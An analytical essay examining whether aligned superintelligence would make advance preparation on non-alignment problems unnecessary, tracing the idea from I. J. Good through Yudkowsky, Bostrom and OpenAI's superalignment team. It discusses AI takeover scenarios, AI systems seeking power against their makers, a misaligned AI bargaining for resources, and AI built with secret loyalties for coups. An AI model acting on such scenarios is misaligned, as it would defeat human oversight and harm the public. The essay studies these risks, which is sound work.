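# Would Aligned Superintelligence Make Advance Preparation Unnecessary?

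## The argument for working only on alignment, premise by premise

Some people who expect AI to surpass human abilities think that nearly all advance effort should go to AI alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) states their argument in order to answer it. If superintelligence turns out catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter. If it turns out aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. Either way, the argument goes, people have no reason to prepare now for anything except alignment.

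The deferral argument is that every problem except alignment can wait until aligned superintelligence exists to solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a broader "all or nothing" outlook as common among people who expect superintelligence, and that outlook is much older than their paper. The deferral argument is short and seems hard to reject at first, partly because several of its assumptions are unstated.

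### What the words mean

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The difference matters because AGI could already cause serious trouble.

"Alignment" can mean two things. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what a particular person or group wants, while a value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own, whatever a particular person tells it. People easily confuse the two. For example, a commenter on *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the problems that would remain after a technical solution to alignment, argued first that developers would surely use a working alignment method, and then that aligned AI would run the economy for everybody's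 benefit. When the essay's author questioned this, the commenter agreed that the first claim was about AI that obeys its makers and the second was about AI that cares about humanity.

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most of the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such fast progress because AI research capacity is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends they measured in early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year, so the number of AI "researchers" the world could run grew about 25-fold a year. If that continues until AI contributes as much research as humans do, total research effort will start to grow at close to the AI rate.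 They think a century's worth of technological progress could then happen in less than a decade.

Advance preparation is the work people do before superintelligence on problems other than alignment. It includes writing treaties and laws, building institutions, doing research and training officials. It addresses post-alignment problems, which are serious problems that would remain or first arise once AI systems are aligned. The essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists several, including deliberate misuse, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error.

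### The five premises

Spelled out, the deferral argument runs as follows.

1. If superintelligence is misaligned, other preparation is wasted.
2. If superintelligence is aligned, it is able to solve the other problems.
3. It arrives before people must decide those problems.
4. The people with power ask for its help and act on it.
5. What remains are questions that advice can answer.

Therefore, only alignment needs work now.

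Premise 1 is about the misaligned case, and the other four are about the aligned case. The short version of the dilemma compresses those four into the claim that "we can use it" to solve everything else. But "can" only covers premise 2. The other premises are needed to claim that people will use the superintelligence in time and that the problem is one this kind of help can solve.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute if misalignment ends in AI takeover, since a treaty on asteroid mining would not help people who had lost control of the Earth. It is weaker if the misaligned AI is not strong enough to be sure of winning. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill asked whether such an AI might accept a deal. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth roughly a quadrillion dollars. If it values every extra dollar equally, people would have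 to guarantee it $500 trillion to make it indifferent between the deal and the attempt. If it is averse to risk, as nearly all humans are, it might accept a far smaller guaranteed sum. But it would have to believe the promise, and people and AI systems have no legal framework for enforcing contracts with each other. Lawyers and legislators would have to build one, and their work would be useful in a case where premise 1 implies it is worthless.

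A defender of the argument can reply that anything that helps prevent AI takeover counts as alignment work in a broad sense. That is reasonable for training AI systems to dislike risk, and perhaps for international agreements to slow AI development until the technical problem is solved. But "only alignment needs work" then covers much more than it seems to. It would also have to cover a problem raised in *Alignment is not all you need*, that developers racing one another might fail to apply a sound alignment method properly. The commenter objects that a developer with a working method has every reason to use it because the alternative is death, but this is a good objection only for developers who believe in the danger.

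Premise 2 concerns only ability. A superintelligence would by definition out-think human experts, but some problems also require things that thinking cannot replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. People must also be able to use the superintelligence's abilities. Joe Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* therefore includes access to the main benefits of superintelligence in its definition of success. Developers who kept an AI harmless by never giving it a hard task would avoid a takeover but make no progress on any other problem.

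Premise 3 is about when people have to make decisions, which may be well before the problems themselves appear. *Alignment is not all you need* answers the suggestion "just use AI to solve these problems" on timing alone, because the problems arrive together with highly capable systems, and earlier AI may not be good enough to help. Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI will probably begin to automate AI research within a year or two. If he is right, the wait for highly capable systems is short, which strengthens the case for deferring work on old problems such as disease, where few decisions fall due in the meantime. A short wait does little to support deferral for problems that AI itself creates, because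 the AI that causes a problem may still come before the AI that can solve it.

The argument also depends on premise 4 because even a timely and correct solution does nothing until someone carries it out. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* offers factory farming as a parallel. It says nearly all moral philosophers agree that the practice is wrong, yet it persists. The argument wouldn't need premise 4 if people handed governing decisions over to a value-aligned AI, because nobody would then have to take its advice. One commenter on the essay defended the deferral argument with this case in mind, referring to adequate values for an autonomous superintelligence. The author replied that hardly anyone is working on AI that solves ethics and then behaves ethically, and that almost all the effort goes into AI that does what people want. The argument still needs premise 4 if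 that is the kind of AI people build.

Premise 5 can fail even when everyone listens to good advice. A good enough adviser solves problems that exist because nobody knows the answer. But two parties who understand the situation perfectly may still want something only one of them can have, or disagree about what would be good. Better advice then helps each pursue its own aim, and may or may not bring them closer to a settlement.

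### A strong conclusion and a weak one

"Only alignment needs work now" can mean two things. The strong conclusion is that no other preparation is needed. It requires the premises to hold for every serious problem, so one clear exception refutes it. The weak conclusion is that other preparation deserves less effort than it would if superintelligence were not coming. It still stands if the premises hold for many problems, or have a fair chance of holding.

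A rough calculation makes the difference plain. Let V be the value that early work on some problem would have if superintelligence never came. Let m be the chance that superintelligence is misaligned and takes over, and let d be the chance that, if it is aligned, it solves the problem anyway, for which premises 2 to 5 must all hold. Grant premise 1 in full. The expected value of the early work is then

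V × (1 − m) × (1 − d).

Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%, which makes m 0.5. If each of premises 2 to 5 independently has an 80% chance of holding for the problem in question, all four hold about 41% of the time, and the early work keeps about 30% of its value. With 95% for each premise, it keeps about 9%. These inputs are only illustrative, and the premises are surely not independent, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Assumptions quite generous to the argument greatly reduce the value of advance preparation without bringing it near zero, which supports the weak conclusion and leaves the strong one unproved.

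The formula also leaves out any benefits of early work that come before superintelligence, and it treats d as fixed, though preparation might raise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants in sensitive posts in the US and UK cannot easily use the best AI models available to the public. Changing the rules that restrict them would make it more likely that officials could use a superintelligent adviser once one existed.

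Most people drawn to the deferral argument probably hold something closer to the weak conclusion. The reader who spoke of autonomous superintelligence wrote that it would "probably" solve the other problems, and concluded that alignment remains the most important problem, not the only one. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the strong version but accept a good deal of the case for waiting. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late in the intelligence explosion, though they would still like a few people to build up expertise.

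The weak conclusion also doesn't settle how much effort other problems should get compared with today. Even if the prospect of superintelligence means a problem should get less effort than it otherwise would, that can still be far more than it gets now. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the danger that AI will concentrate power in very few hands, lists three organisations that do most of the work on this danger, along with scattered efforts elsewhere. Its author belongs to one of the three and so has an interest in the claim, but if the count is roughly right, we could discount the problem steeply because of superintelligence and still have reason to hire more people.

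The strong conclusion, that only alignment needs work, is true by definition if "alignment" means whatever it takes for advanced AI to turn out well for humanity. But the treaties and laws that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary then count as parts of alignment. *Alignment is not all you need* also objects to defining alignment this widely on practical grounds, because doing so bundles together problems that are easier to solve separately.

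### Drug candidates and power grabs

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the manual search for new drug candidates as an example of a task that can wait. If AI will soon make this search dramatically faster, extra human effort today will matter only until that AI arrives, because the AI will then find far more candidates than people had.

The example satisfies all five premises. A list of promising compounds would be useless after an AI takeover. AI should excel at searching through possible molecules. Patients who fall ill in the meantime are harmed by the delay, but it doesn't stop anyone from finding the compound later. Drug companies have strong commercial reasons to ask for AI's help and act on it. Tests can show whether a compound works.

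The example is narrow, though, because getting a drug to patients also takes trials and approvals, which more intelligence does not speed up in the same way. In the US, a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the regulator to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Someone who wants AI-designed drugs to reach patients quickly might do well to work on changing the rules rather than on designing the compounds.

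*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group of people could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. A coup normally needs many willing supporters, above all in the armed forces. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need those supporters, and the head of an AI project might build secret loyalties into its systems.

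Premise 1 still holds in this example, since constitutional safeguards would not stop a superintelligence that had already taken over. Premise 2 may hold too, because an aligned superintelligence could presumably design excellent safeguards. Premise 3 fails because the plotters need only AI good enough to do the soldiers' and officials' jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an attempt of this kind to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI systems can take over more easily with powerful humans on their side. Premise 4 fails because, after a successful power grab, the plotters will control the superintelligence and will not ask it to undo what they did. Premise 5 also fails, because a lack of good advice is not what leads someone to seize power.

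In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, which is the case in which the deferral argument holds that things will work out. A majority of the risk involves a head of government, and routes that involve only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%. These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives no figure but has a similar worry that once every country's military depends on AI to protect it from everyone else's AI, the situation is extremely precarious even if misalignment is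 not an issue.

One could object that concentrated power is less bad than widely shared power. A commenter on *Alignment is not all you need* argued that if many people had superhuman AI, one person bent on revenge could cause a catastrophe. The commenter added that nobody should want a well-meaning winner of the race to share, and nobody could force a malevolent one to. The essay's author accepted that nothing could be done once a malevolent winner emerged, but answered that people can act beforehand to make a benevolent one more likely. The commenter agreed. Acting beforehand to influence who wins is advance preparation, and it concerns a problem that alignment in the sense of obedience does not address.

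Value alignment might change this conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. Plotters whose AI refused them would again need human accomplices. But an intent-aligned system will refuse only if the people directing it want it to, and in a power grab those people may be the plotters.

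## How the view developed

The deferral argument predates the term "alignment", and the people who first made it attached conditions that later versions often drop. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, came close to it in the 1950s. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once someone built a machine good enough to design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

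### The last invention

Good's best-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. It would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

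People who quote this line usually stop before the proviso. A writer for Gizmodo noted that they also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He therefore saw danger in delay as well as in the machine. The proviso is also odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. Good was willing to defer even part of alignment until the machine existed, though people could hardly trust its explanation without some prior assurance that it was docile.

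The "last invention" line asserts premise 2, that aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems, but only for science and technology. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already extended it to government. He expected properly "motivated" machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, and thought they would have to in order to make up for the problems their own existence created. He predicted that they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and that the robots they designed would put people out of work. He did not ask whether the remedies would arrive as early as the problems, as premise 3 requires.

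He came nearer to premise 4, that powerful people ask for the machine's help and act on it, but only in a joke. The machines would be an effective deus ex machina, he wrote, if their suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". With the joke he admitted that people don't follow advice merely because it is right.

Good also worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted the world to end up with only one of these oracles, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines could meet at a summit, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge. He gave no reason why either government would let its machine merge with the other's. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. In a note at the end of the essay, an editor questioned even premise 2. The editor suggested that a very good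 artificial intelligence might be unable to solve some scientific problems for a long time, and that human scientists might have an advantage on them because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

### Which technology should come first

Around the turn of the century, nanotechnology made the argument more urgent. Some technologists feared that self-replicating machines of molecular size could destroy all life, a catastrophe known as "grey goo". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a forum post on the history of this idea, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would come between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology above 70% and wanted people to rush to build friendly AI to prevent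 it. No such catastrophe had happened by the end of 2015, so the original reason for the rush was wrong. The claim that AI should come first doesn't depend on those dates, however, and others made it too. The same post notes that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny" to look after humanity while people developed dangerous technologies.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a benevolent goal system. He used "Friendly AI" to mean something close to value alignment. He described one possibility, the "Sysop scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space. He thought this much power need not be dangerous, because the tendency to abuse power evolved in humans and a designed mind could lack it. Premise 4 is unnecessary in such a world. The same idea returned in the 2026 dispute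 over handover, which means letting AI systems make governing decisions themselves.

By 2004 Yudkowsky was impatient with people who argued about which values a friendly AI should have. He wrote that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would make no difference to the outcome, and that debating them was like planning the victory party before the revolution. This argument applies premise 1 to ethics. It puts the technical problem first, but doesn't imply that the questions about values are easy.

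In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more systematic case about the order in which technologies should be developed. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. He counted superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting because it could reduce a broad range of threats.

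Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology. He concluded that people would probably minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, though "with great care".

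This assumes that people are equally likely to align superintelligence whether or not nanotechnology arrives first. Let *a* be the chance that they fail to align it, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology destroys them if it arrives first. They survive both with probability (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*) if nanotechnology comes first, and 1 − *a* if superintelligence comes first and removes the nanotechnology risk entirely. Superintelligence first therefore looks better however small *n* is. But *a* may be lower if people wait, because they have longer to work on alignment. If *n* is 10% and *a* is 50%, waiting is safer if it brings *a* below about 44%. If *a* is already only 10%, waiting could at best break even, by bringing *a* down to zero. The case for hurrying is therefore weakest when alignment is hard, as most people who want to concentrate on alignment believe it is.

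Bostrom went further than Good on which questions people could leave to superintelligence. He found it hard to think of any problem that it could not solve or at least help with, including questions of ethics and long-term policy. He suggested that people unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge it if they were more intelligent, had better memories and had thought about it long and carefully. But he limited the claim to questions with correct answers that can be found through reasoning and evidence. He therefore treated premise 5, that only questions which advice can answer are left, as a condition, and he didn't say how many moral and political disputes meet it.

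He had a partial answer for conflicts of interest. If the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so making sure everybody gets a share matters more than settling the exact division. This argument works for medicine and material goods, but it doesn't help when two parties both want to be in charge.

Bostrom also warned in the 2003 paper that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He described a false utopia too, a state that people now might think desirable but in which humanity would have irreversibly lost things essential to its flourishing. The AI does exactly what its makers intend in the first case and may do so in the second, so one of the earliest thorough defences of deferral already included ways the future could go badly even if intent alignment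 succeeds. Bostrom proposed giving the superintelligence philanthropic goals from the start, but left open how to make the people in charge choose those goals.

### Problems that moving atoms can solve

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the view its boldest form in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that success with Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem, so people should prefer to face AI before any other technology that carries a catastrophic risk, provided that technology makes AI neither easier nor harder. A Friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem that yields to "moving atoms" or "creative thinking". He considered curing cancer too modest an example, because an AI that could reprogram cells would cure cancer, diabetes and obesity together.

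Yudkowsky's case for premise 3 depended on how fast an AI could act. He imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build the first molecular machines. This might take about a week, or some 19,500 years of thinking time for a mind running a million times faster than a human's. After that, events would move at the AI's pace. If he is right, there would be almost no time for human decisions to come due before the superintelligence was ready. Yudkowsky admitted that this was only a scenario he had thought of, and several steps depend on laboratory work that he assumed would succeed quickly.

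He drew a practical conclusion from this by sorting strategies according to how many people must cooperate. A treaty needs a majority or nearly everyone, while a research project needs only one well-funded group, and he thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. If the first AI to cross some threshold of self-improvement decides the whole future, one group has to get Friendly AI right once, before anyone else builds a less careful system. This argument is probably the clearest reason anyone had given for putting technical work ahead of treaties and institutions. It also makes premise 4 unnecessary, because the first AI can act without waiting for a government to follow its advice.

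All of that reasoning depends on a sudden jump in intelligence, though. Yudkowsky considered such a jump the most probable course, but he said he could not calculate it precisely and that a strategy should not leave people worse off if no jump came. If AI improved gradually, he thought it might be enough for most AI systems to be friendly, and legislation could help by requiring researchers to report publicly how they keep their systems friendly. He also acknowledged that enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier, though he doubted such enhancement would come in time.

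Two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues repeated the hope that well-designed AI could eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks. They doubted that governments could enforce a treaty restricting AI. Such a treaty is a form of advance preparation, but they objected that it would fail, not that superintelligence would make it unnecessary.

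### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but gave more weight to the case for a later arrival, which would leave more time to work on what he called the control problem. He distinguished dangers that build up the longer people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from the danger of a single transition, which doesn't grow simply because people take longer over it. The more someone worries about the first kind, the more reason they have to hurry, while someone who worries mainly about the transition to superintelligence has reason to take longer and prepare.

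Bostrom also extended deferral to philosophy and mathematics. A discovery makes an answer available earlier than it otherwise would be. If superintelligence will soon settle some ancient question, a philosopher who settles it today brings the answer forward by only a few years. He therefore suggested leaving some of the eternal questions to more competent successors, while people concentrate on making sure those successors exist.

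Bostrom wanted people to work on problems whose solutions they need before the intelligence explosion. Premise 3 thus had to be checked for each problem, and any problem that failed the check remained something to work on now. This is the weak conclusion. Although Bostrom was mostly concerned with the control problem, the reasoning applies equally to a treaty or law that people need before the explosion.

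### A certain utopia, on one condition

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found, put numbers on how good the future would be in different cases, giving 100% for success. Describing this as certainty that aligned AI leads to utopia, as people sometimes do, omits most of his claim.

Soares gave that figure for a "strong utopia", an outcome that realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. It was conditional on people solving the problem of aligning superintelligence with their ideal preferences, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If they deployed a superintelligence without such preferences, he expected it would probably destroy humanity. In that case, he gave a 90% chance to a universe largely without conscious experience and 10% to one that was good on balance.

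The 100% follows almost directly from the condition. An AI that is powerful enough to shape the future, and is trying to bring about what people would want on ideal reflection, will produce something very good by that standard. The condition also includes premises 4 and 5, because such an AI doesn't wait for rulers to consult it and has already taken account of what people would want. A person can accept Soares's figure and still expect a bad future from an AI that faithfully obeys a company or a general. Most developers are trying to build that kind of AI, and it doesn't obviously fit either of his two cases.

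### Building AI first and using it on alignment

AI companies had a simpler version of this view. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, used to describe their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. That description includes premise 2 but omits alignment.

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a plan to defer much of alignment as well. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its first goal was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. The team planned to develop a training method that worked even on tasks too hard for people to judge, check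 the resulting system for dangerous behaviour, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

The plan resembles Good's proviso in that a machine would tell people how to keep more powerful machines under control, and they would have to trust it first. It also needs a version of premise 3 in which AI becomes good enough at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. OpenAI's announcement said that managing the risks would also require new governance institutions, which goes against the strong conclusion.

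The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. This doesn't show that AI can't help align AI, because the team never built its automated researcher. But it does bear on premise 4, because OpenAI had chosen the goal itself and publicly promised the resources, and according to Leike, who ran the work, it still let commercial priorities get in the way. His account is one side of a dispute.

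### The critics name the view

As the laboratories made their plans, other writers began to ask what problems would remain if alignment succeeded. In 2022 the AI researcher Stephen Casper argued that technical work alone could not deal with the long-term risks. In his view, whoever controlled the first transformative AI would have to succeed at alignment, keep others from building dangerous systems, be benevolent, and remain stable. The last three of these requirements are political. The following year Ajeya Cotra recommended reserving "alignment" for AI that always tries to do what its designers intend. On that definition, even perfect alignment techniques would leave open the problems of misuse, inequality, global stability, and how to combine different people's preferences.

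*Alignment is not all you need* gathered several of these concerns in one short essay in early 2025 and said that none of them was new. Its objection on timing denies premise 3 and answers a common reply, which the essay attributes to nobody. The essay also suggested that people had neglected the subject partly because AI companies and governments, which have often set the terms of the debate, find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the culprits. That may explain some of the neglect, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who worked outside the companies, concentrated on controlling the machine. Their stated reasons had more to do with speed and the power of a first mover.

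In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited two examples of the "all or nothing" outlook: Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* and an essay by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, on how AI affects the expected value of the future. Yudkowsky's title expresses the "nothing" half of the outlook, that an AI lacking the full range of human values would produce a future worth very little. That claim alone doesn't establish the "all" half, that an aligned AI would secure nearly all of the future's value, or that people will use an obedient AI well.

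The critics were therefore answering a view that people held, though few of the writers they were answering had defended the strong conclusion in print. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the case for waiting, but they warn against reading them as saying that work on AI governance had only ever been about misalignment. They object to applying one answer to every problem. They ask when people can defer a problem to aligned superintelligence, which is close to the test Bostrom had proposed for philosophy in 2014. They apply this test to political problems such as agreements to share power, which they think are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins.

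## Why waiting for aligned AI can be the right choice

The best reason to wait is that AI may soon give people far more help than they have now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI would accomplish far more than anyone who searches for drug candidates by hand today. The same reasoning applies to any problem where AI can do the work.

### How later labour swamps early work

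Suppose that from some date AI does 100,000 researcher-years of work on a problem every month, the output of 1.2 million people working full time. If the problem takes 50,000 researcher-years to solve, AI solves it in half a month. If people had already done 100 researcher-years of useful work on it, AI would have 49,900 left and would finish a thousandth of a month earlier, or about 45 minutes. The time saved doesn't depend on the size of the problem, as long as it takes more than 100 researcher-years. In general, early work of *E* researcher-years brings the solution forward by *E*/*R*, where *R* is the rate at which AI works.

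If 100 researcher-years of work done before AI arrives bring forward the cure for a disease that kills 10,000 people a day by 45 minutes, they save about 300 lives. Without AI, if 10,000 human researchers were working on the disease, the same work would bring the cure forward by about 3.65 days and save roughly 36,500 lives. The prospect of AI has cut the value of the early work by a factor of about 120. If the same people could do other work that would be equally valuable without AI and would keep even a tenth of that value with it, they should probably do that instead.

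AI will have many problems to work on, so each may get only a small share of its labour. With a 1% share, the work would take about three days instead of 45 minutes. But the figure of 100,000 researcher-years a month could be far too low. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. A billion of them, working on one problem at only human speed, would do 100 researcher-years of work in about three seconds.

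The calculation assumes that this labour arrives soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation between the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, people could easily use a solution found in 2030 for a decade before full automation.

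It also assumes that a large workforce can replace time. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord analysed the timing of work on existential risk for the Global Priorities Project and considered, among other factors, serial depth. Some work has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the last, and extra workers speed it up much less than work that can be divided among them. Starting early on such problems is therefore worth more than one would estimate from researcher-years alone.

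The most important assumption is that nobody needs the answer before AI labour arrives. Suppose a parliament votes on a law in March and AI labour becomes available in June. The legislators can use only the 100 researcher-years of work that people did beforehand, because the 100,000 researcher-years a month available from June come too late for the vote.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more general case for waiting in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview. He argued that people who save their resources will have more to spend later and will know more about the problem by then. Anyone who wants to spend early therefore has to show that their case is an exception, for example because a choice comes unusually early. Hanson applied this reasoning to AI risk. According to AI Impacts' summary, he expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late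 and doubted that large-scale coordination was needed in advance.

Hanson's argument is a problem for people who want to work only on alignment, because later labour would far exceed early alignment research too. Many researchers are counting on that. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Some alignment work still can't wait, because people must be able to trust those AI systems before using their research. This reason to start early applies equally to any other problem on which people must act before they have AI help they can trust.

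### The wrong problem and too few people

People who start early may also prepare for the wrong thing. Ord called this nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the less people know about what will help. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of the last hundred years squeezed into the decade after 1925, and conclude that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the resulting challenges. If governments had believed Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast and spent fifteen years building defences against nanotechnology, they would have prepared for a catastrophe that did not happen.

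This objection is stronger against detailed plans than against general preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to improve decision-making broadly, partly because that would help with challenges nobody has thought of. Ord likewise recommended spending the following decade on setting the right course, improving one's own abilities and building up the field, all of which are useful in many possible futures.

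Preparation may also take people away from alignment. A 2023 estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers in the world at 300. The field has changed since then, but it is still small next to the effort to make AI more capable. The abstract of *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) puts the ratio of investment between the two at roughly 100 to 1. If alignment is that short of people, moving a talented machine-learning researcher from alignment to space law could be a serious mistake.

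Few space lawyers could do alignment research, though, so leaving them idle would not help. Money is easier to move than people, and funders do have to choose between alignment and the problems that would remain after it is solved. But they should also consider who else will fund each. Michael Dickens argues in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* that AI companies care about alignment and are working on it, but mostly ignore the later problems. He thinks Anthropic is making a weak effort on a few of them. Because those problems get so little attention, an extra dollar may do more good there even if alignment matters more.

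### What solving alignment would give people

Carlsmith's account of alignment suits the deferral argument because he wants to get people good help, and leaves it to them to decide what to do with it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, he says people have solved the problem when they meet four conditions:

- They have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power against their makers' intentions and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
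- They have access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- They have built superintelligent AI agents, systems that make plans and carry them out.
- They can safely get those agents to use the abilities that produce the main benefits.

He cares most about the benefits that would help people through the arrival of advanced AI itself. A superintelligence could help them make the next generation of AI safe, deal with reckless developers, improve governance and coordination, and think through hard ethical questions. He thinks people today should leave the problem of controlling the most powerful possible minds to the first superintelligences. He argues that if they try their hardest and fail, humans would not have done any better alone.

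The most persuasive case for waiting is probably Carlsmith's. He warns against trying to solve the whole future in advance, and he would be satisfied if people in a few years could get safe, superintelligent help with their own problems.

Carlsmith also says that solving alignment in his sense is not "enough on its own", particularly if there is a lot of competition. A developer might solve it when a rogue AI is already loose somewhere else. The developer might also have too little power to restrain less careful rivals, or an alignment method too slow or expensive to keep up with them. Solving alignment by his definition doesn't even guarantee that people will keep control for the first few decades after superintelligence arrives. How fierce the competition is at that point will depend partly on what governments and companies agreed beforehand, and a superintelligence can't go back and negotiate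 those agreements.

### What a coin flip does to other preparation

Even if premise 1 is entirely true, a probability *m* of a takeover only multiplies the expected value of other preparation by (1 − *m*). If *m* is 0.5, the preparation keeps half its value. To reduce its value by 99%, *m* would have to be 0.99.

The figure of 0.5 comes from Christiano, who gave it in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. It is one of the highest recent estimates from a prominent researcher. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the chance is much lower because he doesn't expect people to go that fast, but he thinks the risk remains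 exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion, since nobody has a quantitative model of a takeover.

His estimates for shorter periods have risen quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A week after the first lecture he put it at about 10% for the next year, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

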